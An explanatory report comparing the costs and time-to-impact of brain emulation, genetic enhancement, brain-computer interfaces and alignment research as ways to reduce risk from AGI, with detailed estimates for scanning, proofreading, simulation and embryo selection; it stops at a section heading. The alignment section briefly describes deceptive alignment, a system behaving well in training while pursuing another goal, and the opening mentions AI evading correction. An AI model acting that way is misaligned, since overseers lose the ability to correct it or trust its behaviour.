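# Cost and time-to-impact of four routes to safer AI: brain emulation, genetic enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and alignment research

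## The four routes and what has to be compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, though forecasters define the threshold differently. Some researchers fear that such systems could pursue goals nobody intended, and that people could no longer correct them. The worst outcomes, called existential risks, would kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. People have proposed very different ways to lower that risk. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Whole brain emulation, genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces are meant to produce smarter people, or copies of trustworthy ones, in the hope that they would handle the arrival of AGI better than anyone can now.

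A donor or government with a limited budget has to choose among these programmes, which are hard to compare. An alignment result might be useful within months, while a genetic programme yields nothing until a child has grown up. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and a method that is ready too late may be useless.

### What each route builds

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's activity from its measured structure and the rules its neurons follow. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons describes the aim as replicating all the biological processes of a human brain. The work has two parts, scanning and functionalization. Scanning records which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical memo, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the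 junctions between them. Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Functionalization means learning how neurons respond to their inputs and how their connections change with experience.

Supporters hope a working emulation would reduce AI risk in one of several ways. People could copy someone they trust and set the copies to work on safety problems. Engineers could improve an emulation into a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any person's, that at least began as a human being. More modestly, researchers could study an emulation to learn about human values. TsviBT (2024) warns in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that a half-successful emulation project could itself be a major advance towards AGI, and that the resulting system's size would not be limited by a skull.

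Genetic enhancement relies on the statistical link between genes and measured intelligence. Geneticists use that link to calculate polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Parents could use these scores to choose among embryos. Stronger methods would alter the germline (eggs, sperm and embryos) so that every cell of the resulting child carried many favourable variants. TsviBT, who worked on alignment for about a decade before turning to enhancement, wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. On a normal curve, that is about one person in a trillion, so probably nobody alive is at that level. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but TsviBT puts its optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations.

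The children would then have to grow up, and enough of them would have to choose to work on alignment, or on the treaties and institutions that might restrain AI. Some would surely choose to build more powerful AI instead. TsviBT, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), accepts this objection but argues that good outcomes require more new ideas than bad outcomes, so extra brainpower should favour good outcomes. He also expects smarter AI developers to recognise the danger sooner. Both replies are plausible, but they are based on general principles, and there is no evidence yet from enhanced people.

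A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Today's devices are medical. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes implants and other supervised devices that give conversational text and natural-sounding speech to people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost entirely paralysed. Restoring a lost ability is different from making a healthy researcher better at hard problems. TsviBT doubts that linking a brain to a computer would make a researcher better in this way, because programmers do not know what computations would be useful to neurons. He has more hope for links between distant areas of one brain, or between two people's brains. This route is attractive because an adult who already works on alignment could have the implant.

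Alignment research has the fewest steps between research and safer AI. A researcher finds a way to train or check an AI system, a developer adopts it, and the system is less likely to act against people's intentions. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes several methods for helping people judge work that is too complex to check directly: breaking a task into smaller ones, training AI systems to imitate human evaluators, and having systems debate each other so that reviewers look at the revealing points. Critics reply that people might still be unable to tell whether a system had been helpful. These methods also don't rule out deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal.

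*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment is whether the trained system pursues that objective. Training competitiveness is how much effort it takes to build a system this way compared with a rival's less careful method. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what a rival's can. A method could meet the first two criteria and still do little good if developers found it too expensive to use.

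### Why enhancement entered the debate

The case for enhancement rests on the claim that alignment may be too hard for the people now alive to solve in the time they have. If alignment were merely unfinished, the obvious response would be to hire more alignment researchers.

The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb made an early version of this argument in *We have to Upgrade*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. He starts from four premises: AGI seems inevitable; people as they are now will lose control soon after it arrives; keeping it aligned looks very hard, since it would be far smarter than its makers and would keep changing; and even if the fears about control and alignment prove wrong, people lack the wisdom for so much power. McCaleb concludes that there is no good outcome unless people become superintelligent too, most likely through BCIs.

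McCaleb guessed that an upgrade was about 15 years away, with "very big error bars", and that people had about six years of control left: three or four until AGI, then two or three more until they lost control. On those figures, the upgrade would arrive about nine years too late. McCaleb recognized this and proposed both speeding up the science, with more money, people and AI assistance, and slowing AI development. One commenter, who had left a neuroscience PhD for AI safety, thought slowing AI was far more promising. In his view, extra effort would delay AI more easily than it would shorten the enhancement research.

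Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for smarter humans without appealing to a race between the two technologies. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real insight from a false one. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that a failed attempt at aligning a superintelligence would kill everyone, so the theory has to be right on "the first critical try", as another page of the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, puts it. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might know when they were fooling themselves. The argument depends on the premise that ordinary trial and error will not work, which many alignment researchers reject because they expect to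 learn from weaker systems whose failures are survivable.

The opposing view is that AI will arrive before any enhancement matters. The 2026 memo on emulation predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, while expert forecasts for a human emulation begin in the mid-2040s. Once AGI exists, AI systems would do most cognitive work far more cheaply than an emulated person could. Riccardo Zucco raised the same objection to genetic enhancement in the discussion under TsviBT's *New cause area* (2026), because a child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Zucco argued that it would be better to align AI first and let it develop enhancement afterwards. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, also told McCaleb to expect little from enhancement before AGI.

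TsviBT shortens the wait to 15 or 20 years, arguing that John von Neumann was contributing to mathematics at about 20, and denies that anyone should be confident of AGI within 15 years. But he also concedes most of the point about timing, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that enhancement should not be pursued alongside AI development. They want the AI companies shut down first. The memo is on the other side of the debate, but its best case for funding emulation also assumes a global moratorium. So the disagreement is more about whether the world will enforce a pause (a halt or slowdown in the development of more capable AI), or get a delay by luck, than about how fast enhancement could go. Advocates of enhancement also tend to overlook that a pause long enough to raise a generation of geniuses would give ordinary alignment researchers several more decades, so enhancement is worth only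 what it adds to their progress.

### Four different costs

A price in this debate may refer to any of four costs: a field's one-off cost of developing a method, the cost of applying it to each person or copy, the hourly or yearly cost of keeping the result going, and the cost of reaching enough people, or running enough copies, to change what happens with AI.

Emulation has very different one-time, per-person and running costs. According to the memo, learning the rules that neurons follow is plausibly close to a one-time expense, because most differences between individuals lie in the wiring. Each new person requires a fresh scan, and each hour of thought uses computing time. Even if scans were free, the world's stock of chips would limit how many emulations could run at once. On the memo's central estimate, 1% of all AI computing power at the end of 2026 would support about 20.

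| Route | Developing the method | Each person or copy | Keeping it going | Reaching enough to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | A scanning process and a model of how neurons work | One brain scan | Computing time | Chips for many copies |
| Genetic enhancement | A safe way to make an embryo with a chosen genome | Laboratory work and fertility treatment | Little beyond an ordinary upbringing | Many willing parents |
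| Brain-computer interfaces | Electrodes that connect far more neurons with less damage | A device and brain surgery | Maintenance and replacement | Healthy adults who accept surgery |
| Alignment research | Salaries and computing for experiments | Extra work on each AI system | Monitoring systems in use | Adoption by the leading developers |

Mixing up the columns produces bad comparisons. A clinic's fee for testing embryos is almost no guide to the cost of a programme that would give the world a thousand exceptional researchers. An alignment laboratory's annual budget leaves out what developers must spend to apply its findings, which is the expense at issue in Hubinger's test of training competitiveness.

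### Time-to-impact

Time-to-impact is the number of years between spending money and a change in the risk from AI. For the purposes of comparison it is a sum:

time-to-impact = research + approval + growing up or training + spread + the work then done

Forecasts often cover only the first stage. McCaleb's 15-year estimate covers the time to the upgrade itself, with no separate allowance for the later stages. A commenter on his post objected that even with prototypes that reliably made chimpanzees much smarter, adapting them for people, passing ethical review and completing the studies would likely take 15 years. Spread can also be slow. TsviBT (2026), in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, expects the need for surgery to hold back the uptake of brain implants. For the final stage, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine many enhanced researchers working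 on alignment for years or decades.

Even if a safe and legal method of strong genetic enhancement existed today, the first enhanced researchers would need 15 to 25 years to grow up, so they would start work between about 2041 and 2051. Ten years of research would put their results in the 2050s at the earliest. Adding up the stages of a route overestimates the total time when stages overlap, as when a factory builds microscopes while biologists are still studying neurons. But the years a child spends growing up cannot overlap with the research that has to come before its conception.

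Growing up is the plainest case of serial time, the part of a programme's duration that more money cannot shorten. Other parts respond well to money. The memo reckons that scanning a brain in one month instead of a year would take twelve times as many microscopes and robots. Yet fixing, slicing and staining the tissue would still need several weeks, however many machines stood ready. In rough terms,

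duration = serial time + (work that people or machines can share ÷ number of people or machines)

and as the budget grows only the second term shrinks. Functionalization has a floor of its own, because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start, and a second batch has to wait for the results of the first. A small field also takes time to absorb money. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and a billion dollars cannot at once produce the trained staff and laboratories to spend it well.

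### A common unit, and what it cannot settle

To compare such different programmes, some funders express the benefit in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of existential risk removed. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 10%, a project worth one basis point would lower it to 9.99%. Dividing the benefit by the money spent gives basis points per billion dollars. *.01% Fund*, a proposal for a new grant-maker, suggested paying between $100 million and $1 billion for each basis point, or one to ten basis points per billion, but described those prices as off-the-cuff.

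Nobody can observe the quantity this unit measures, so estimates come from multiplying guesses. TsviBT thinks that having strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by "a percentage point or something" (100 basis points). The memo's rough calculation for emulation assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and a 10% chance that politics then permits a moratorium, among other factors, and gives a reduction of 0.03 basis points for $100 million. The two figures concern different routes and different sums of money, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much the estimates depend on assumptions about timing and politics.

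The harder problem is that the routes need different kinds of estimate. Emulation, genetic enhancement and BCIs each have an imaginable end point: a copied mind that reasons like the original, an adult with the intended abilities, or an implant that makes its user markedly better at solving problems. An analyst must guess the total cost of reaching it, and that cost is very uncertain. TsviBT labels the summary of his own comparison a "table of made-up numbers", and Schons, in a passage that the memo quotes, warns that even a mouse emulation could easily cost ten times his estimate. Funders of alignment research can add up what they spend each year, but they have no agreed test for when the work is done. Hubinger compared eleven proposals in 2020, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the alignment problem as still open. For this route,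 an analyst must instead guess how much safety another year's spending adds.

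## Brain emulation: the price and duration of scanning, modelling and running a brain

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to preserve and slice the tissue, photograph the slices, trace each neuron through the images, correct tracing errors, record how living neurons behave, fit a mathematical model to the recordings, and run the model on a computer. Nobody has completed all these steps for any animal, even the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists mapped its 302 neurons in the 1970s and 80s, which took more than ten years according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Every price estimate for a human emulation is therefore an extrapolation from work on worms, flies and small blocks of mouse brain.

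Most plans involve mapping a mouse brain before a human one. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, published a plan for a mouse connectome, a map of all the neurons in the brain and the connections between them. Schons reports the plan's estimates as $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for proofreading (correcting errors in the tracing), and up to 17 years for the whole project. Schons now thinks new methods could complete the project in about five years for $100 million.

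### Preserving, slicing and imaging

Chemical fixation keeps the tissue from decaying. For electron microscopy, technicians then stain the brain with osmium, a heavy metal that makes cell membranes visible, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. Staining and cutting both get harder as the block gets bigger. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary by Abbott, Bock and colleagues, listed staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly, and cutting it without losing any, among the problems still to be solved. A lost slice interrupts the tracing of every neuron that ran through it. The MICrONS project stained and sliced one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of the brain. The team cut 28,000 slices and mapped about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, The New York Times reported in 2025.

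An electron microscope then photographs each slice. People in the field count this work in scope-years, one scope-year being one microscope running for one year. The sceptical 2026 memo on emulation uses a figure of 80 scope-years for a mouse, and it is easy to see where that comes from. Divide the tissue into cubes 10 nanometres on a side, fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres. A cubic millimetre contains 10^15 of these cubes, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17. According to the memo, the best electron microscopes image between 100 and 200 million cubes a second. At the faster speed,

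5 × 10^17 cubes ÷ (2 × 10^8 cubes per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 80 years

of microscope time, or four years for 20 microscopes. At the slower speed it would be 160 scope-years. The Wellcome plan had 20 microscopes running for about five years, which is 100.

The memo's figure of 80 scope-years is a projection. The memo describes it in the past tense, but nobody has done the scan, and no whole mouse connectome exists.

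Completed scans have gone much more slowly. In September 2026 an international team published a connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,700 neurons. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the imaging took seven electron microscopes a year. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a fly brain's volume as 0.0175 cubic millimetres, so a mouse brain is more than 28,000 times larger. At the fly team's pace, scanning one would take about 200,000 microscope-years. This somewhat overstates the gap between the fly scan and the mouse projection, because the team also scanned the nerve cord, fly neurons are thinner and need finer images, and the microscopes worked by repeatedly shaving and re-scanning a solid surface. Even so, the projection assumes that 20 machines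 will run for years, imaging each cubic millimetre hundreds or thousands of times faster than the fly team's microscopes did.

Expansion microscopy uses light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, and it swells to about twenty times its original width. A light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, but after expansion that corresponds to about 10 nanometres of original tissue. Fluorescent dyes can also mark particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, whereas different receptors look alike in the greyscale images from electron microscopes. The memo's estimate is four to six proteins per round of staining and up to 20 over several rounds. This information matters later in the pipeline because the strength and behaviour of a connection depend on its proteins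 as well as its shape.

### Tracing and proofreading

Software outlines the cells in each image and joins the outlines into three-dimensional neurons. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses two into one. Human proofreaders scroll through the images to find and fix these errors.

Estimates of how long proofreading takes vary widely. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* gives about 100,000 person-years for a mouse brain, or just under three hours per neuron if a person works 2,000 hours a year. Schons writes that one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and at 40 hours each the whole brain would take 1.4 million person-years. He also gives a price of about $1,000 for proofreading a rodent neuron, which comes to $70 billion for a mouse brain, three to ten times the Wellcome range. Perhaps teams differ in how thoroughly they correct each neuron. Any claim to have cut the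 cost of proofreading by some factor therefore relies on an uncertain baseline.

The most ambitious attempt to remove this cost comes from the non-profit E11 Bio. Its method makes each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, which works as a barcode. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. If the software loses track of a fibre and finds one with the same barcode a little further on, it can join the two without human review. About 270 neurons in a whole mouse brain would share each barcode, but they could be confused only where they ran close together. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, expects further development to yield millions or even billions of combinations.

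Google Research's PATHFINDER works on greyscale images instead. Its neural network learned from thousands of human-checked neurons how real ones branch and curve, and in what proportions. When the software proposes joining two neuron fragments, the network scores how biologically plausible the result is and rejects implausible joins. Schons credits PATHFINDER with cutting human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

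The table gives a rough check of whether these advances add up to $100 million. Payne breaks the Wellcome estimate into stages and claims savings for two of them, from light microscopes that do the same work at a tenth of the cost and tracing software that is 10 to 100 times cheaper to run. The table applies these savings and PATHFINDER's.

| Stage | Wellcome estimate, as Payne gives it | Claimed saving | Cost after saving |
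|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10 times | $30 million |
| Aligning images and tracing | $800 million | 10 to 100 times | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 80 times | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | about $130–370 million |

These advances bring the price down to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which matches Schons's estimate for a first mouse connectome elsewhere in the same essay. This estimate is optimistic because it combines the cheap imaging of expanded tissue with a proofreading tool for greyscale images, and it takes each developer's claims at face value. Reaching $100 million would mean almost eliminating human proofreading. Later connectomes would cost less because the microscopes would already be in place, and Schons expects each further mouse to cost tens of millions of dollars.

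The five-year schedule is more doubtful than the price. Payne predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be ready in five years if E11 increased both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold every year. Schons, writing in 2026, also gives about five years, but he thanks Payne among the experts he consulted, so their agreement is weak evidence. Funders are planning for longer. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Wellcome recommended a goal of 10 to 15 years.

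### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200,000 cubic millimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse. Multiplying the mouse projection by this factor gives

80 scope-years × 2,400 = 192,000 scope-years,

or about 190,000 in the memo's rounding. An electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, lasts three to five years and needs about its own price again in maintenance over that time. The memo concludes that scanning one human brain would currently cost on the order of $100 billion. Its inputs allow almost anything from $40 billion to more than $1 trillion.

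The best published method for tracing neurons with expansion microscopy, LICONN, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. That is about 1.3 cubic millimetres per scope-year, so a human brain would take some 900,000 scope-years. LICONN used ordinary microscopes, and existing faster ones capture data at 56 times the rate, which would reduce the total to about 16,000 scope-years, the memo's more hopeful figure. With microscopes at up to $250,000 each, a scan lasting one year would need about $4 billion of equipment. But the faster microscopes do not yet have the resolution to trace every neuron. The estimate assumes that engineers can combine their speed with LICONN's resolution, which no one has done.

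The one-year scan needs 16,000 microscopes, but manufacturers worldwide make only a few hundred research microscopes of these kinds a year. Technicians would also have to cut the brain into 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks, then embed, swell and stain each one over four or five days. The memo estimates that this would take 1,000 to 2,000 people working full-time. Extra rounds of staining to read more proteins would multiply the microscope time. These staffing and manufacturing figures come from the memo's appendices, which its author says are mostly the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and less polished than the main text. The arithmetic mostly holds up, but the figures are rough guesses because no such industry exists.

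Storing the images would also be expensive. At one byte per cube, scanning a human brain would produce about 10^21 bytes, and even after hundredfold compression, a year of cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion at current prices. Payne notes that storing the raw images of a mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. He concludes that software will have to process the images as they arrive and keep only a reduced version.

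Whether any of this is feasible depends on proofreading. Expert reviewers of one cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and at that rate a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. An eightyfold saving would still leave nearly four billion hours, or about two million people working for a year. A mouse project could conceivably pay people to correct the software's errors, but a human project has to wait for software that needs almost no correction.

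### Recording activity and fitting the neurons

A connectome leaves out how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs and how quickly it recovers after firing. Modellers represent each neuron with equations that have adjustable parameters, at least hundreds for a neuron with a few synapses, and they need recordings from living brains to set them. The best data come from recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the same brain. A collaboration between Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus has done this for one larval zebrafish after hundreds of attempts, recording 70,000 neurons while the fish performed tasks. This line of work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

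No method can yet record every neuron in larger brains. Implanted electrodes usually pick up about 1,000 neurons at a time, and each electrode damages the tissue it passes through. Optical methods, which make active neurons glow, can follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, but only in a small region near the surface. Schons's target is to record every neuron 200 times a second. That would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse, about 700 times the optical rate, and 17 trillion for a person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. They expect coverage in larger brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future, even as complete maps of those brains become feasible.

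Emulating a mammal therefore depends on inferring what neurons do from their shape, connections and proteins, which researchers can measure after death. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. He thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it would need. These studies seem good value, because a scan would cost billions and be of little use for emulation if the inference fails.

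Some work in flies has been encouraging. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the complete wiring of about 140,000 fly neurons and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well and reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to prevent interference, and the model did not fly, learn or court a mate.

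Learning may be the most expensive part. When people learn, the connections between their neurons change over minutes, hours and days, and most brain models leave these changes out. According to the memo, an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. It would be useless as an alignment researcher. To find the rules of change, biologists could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a controlled way, wait, and then preserve them and measure their molecules. Each measurement destroys the cell and so captures only one moment. The memo puts the cost at $30 to $100 per measurement, which gives these totals for a campaign of about a year:

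| Measurements | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right. A million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of what surrounds it. If the rules depend heavily on context, or on how different types of neuron interact, the number could be 100 million or more, and learning the rules would then cost more than the $4 billion scan. These figures also come from the appendices. Simulating the molecules would avoid growing cells and reveal the whole history of each change, but it would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million per simulated measurement.

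Small errors in the rules could have large effects. The memo points out that antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all alter mood or memory by interfering with the same molecular machinery. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as a recognisable copy of someone and then drift, as a person might after months on a drug. Checking for this would take months, because the drift takes that long to appear.

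### Running the model

On the memo's central estimate, running one emulation takes about 20,000 AI chips (GPUs) comparable to Nvidia's H100. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that costs $40,000 an hour. The number of chips depends on memory rather than calculating speed, because the computer has to hold the state of trillions of synapses, around two million gigabytes in all, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes.

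A straightforward simulation would need between 400,000 and a million chips, because it would update every synapse 10,000 times a second. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of those updates would change nothing. The memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, depending on how much computation programmers can save by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, storing many of the numbers at lower precision and deleting the weakest connections. Nobody has validated deleting connections in detailed brain simulations.

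Schons also arrives at 20,000 GPUs for a human brain, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because his figure is for the simplest possible model neurons and he expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data. The closest thing to a real test is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. Each simulated neuron had an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain.

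An emulated researcher working 2,000 hours a year at human speed would cost $80 million a year. If the emulation could run at five times human speed, which is about the upper limit according to the memo, the same work would cost $16 million. An hour of thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional's. Chips will presumably be much cheaper by the time anyone has a human brain emulation to run on them, so these prices apply more to an emulation that arrived unexpectedly early than to one in the 2040s.

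### Schons's forecast for the whole project

Schons's forecast depends on first accurately emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, which no one has done yet. He thinks this could take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. If it works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could arrive ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later.

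The central estimate for the whole project is lower than the same essay's estimate for one part of it. Schons puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, and an emulation needs much more than a connectome. The two figures probably assume different prices. Schons gets the $100 billion by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by about 1,000 and assuming today's prices for microscopes and storage. The central estimate is for the late 2040s, so it holds only if scanning becomes several times cheaper over the next two decades.

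The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Mapping a human connectome for $30 billion would require a cost of about 35 cents per neuron, and human neurons are much larger and more tangled than a fly's. If scanning prices don't fall far enough, the total would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which is still within Schons's error bars. A budget for the human project should therefore start from the full range rather than the central figure.

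Schons also forecasts a less useful product than many supporters of this route want. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains and to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. He treats copying an individual as a further, more speculative step, and gives no date or price for it. Anyone hoping to run copies of a trusted alignment researcher would have to wait for that step.

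Much of this schedule consists of steps that must happen in order, so more money cannot shorten that part. Researchers need a working emulation of a fly or fish to find out which biological details matter, then one of a mouse to test the methods on a mammal. Only then would it make sense to scan a human brain, because scanning destroys the brain and might fail to record the right details. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the pipeline but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of dependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

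### Lo-fi emulation

Some supporters hope to avoid most of these costs with a "lo-fi" emulation. They would train an AI model to imitate a person's brain signals and behaviour, using recordings that don't harm the person, instead of mapping every synapse.

The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, is the large effort closest to brain emulation, although its organisers call their goal a "digital twin" rather than an emulation. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. Scanning volunteers for five years is a smaller undertaking than slicing a human brain into a million blocks. Stanford has not disclosed the budget.

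The savings come from giving up detail. The project will use functional MRI, which measures blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Neither can distinguish individual neurons. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, and many different underlying arrangements could produce the same signal if it blends even a fraction of them. The memo therefore expresses strong scepticism that such measurements could reveal how synapses change.

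Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the causes inside the brain. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would recall the event or report that it could not.

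This loss is serious for AI safety because supporters want emulations on the grounds that a copied human brain should have human motives, even in situations nobody has planned for. With a lo-fi copy, there is evidence of this only for situations like those in its training data. In other situations, people would have to work out whether to trust it, as they already do with other AI systems. A lo-fi model could still be worth building as a scientific tool.

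Another way to save money would be to build a full emulation and then train a smaller neural network to imitate it. This might greatly reduce running costs, but it would still require the expensive scan first. The memo suggests, as a guess, that a compressed copy could reproduce a person's next few seconds fairly cheaply, but expresses doubt that it would stay faithful over months or years of thinking.

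### What the field spends now

Very little money goes specifically to brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the longer report, puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That figure depends heavily on what counts as basic neuroscience, and the AI model that helped with the memo gave $2–4 billion as a more reasonable figure. The memo's estimate for work aimed specifically at emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Zanichelli and colleagues think the workforce is probably no larger than 5,000 people, even including neighbouring fields.

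New grants in late 2026 have done little to change this. In September the US National Science Foundation awarded $19 million over five years for a shared imaging observatory, which Davi Bock of the University of Vermont will lead with partners at the University of California San Diego. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) lists pilot projects on the eye cells of sharks and other animals and on single-celled organisms. Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, so few people are better placed to attempt a mouse brain. But The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he would rather make the technology available for many smaller comparative studies than map another "Mount Everest" connectome. That may well be the better choice for biology,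 but it means that connectomics grants do not necessarily fund work towards emulation.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists an emulation of an insect-sized brain and a first mouse connectome at $100 million or more each, a mouse emulation at $1 billion or more, and a human emulation at $10 billion or more, with governments, philanthropists and industry all contributing. If the field receives about $30 million a year, the insect-sized project alone would take more than three years of its funding, and the mouse emulation more than 30. Schons's dates therefore depend on a large increase in spending that has not yet begun.

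## Genetic enhancement: cheap selection, unsolved engineering and a generation of waiting

Unlike brain emulation, genetic enhancement is already on sale in a weak form. Several companies test embryos created through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and some of them predict each embryo's adult IQ. Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ adds a few points. The large gains that might matter for AI safety depend on methods nobody has made to work in people: selecting over several generations of cells in a laboratory, making hundreds of genetic edits before birth, or editing the brain cells of adults.

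IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so TsviBT's target of seven standard deviations is about 105 points above average.

### Choosing among embryos

A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a screening company reads their DNA and calculates polygenic scores. The parents then decide which embryo to implant. How much they can expect to gain depends on how many embryos they have and how much the predictions differ between them:

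expected gain = E(n) × σ

E(n) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean. For ten draws it is 1.54. σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos.

To find σ, take a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, roughly the figure TsviBT gives for a published score in 2024. Its correlation with IQ is √0.12, or about 0.35, so its predictions for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × 0.35 = 5.2 points. Embryos with the same parents differ less than strangers do. About half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, which reduces the spread by a factor of √2:

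σ = 15 × √0.12 ÷ √2 ≈ 3.7 points

expected gain from ten embryos = 1.54 × 3.7 ≈ 5.7 points

More accurate genetic scores would raise the gain, up to a limit. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, analyzes the economics using the technology of 2016 and 2017. The best score then available gave a gain of about three points from ten embryos. Branwen calculated that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the variance in intelligence scores. A genetic score that captured all of it would give about nine points from the same ten embryos. The table applies the formula to both levels of accuracy.

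| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 12% of variance | Score explains 33% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 40 | 8 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 15 points |

Extra embryos soon add little, because each additional IQ point requires a much rarer embryo. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Shulman did this work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group (MIRI, *New Paper*, 2013), so people worried about AI have been studying this route for more than a decade.

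### Why real gains are smaller

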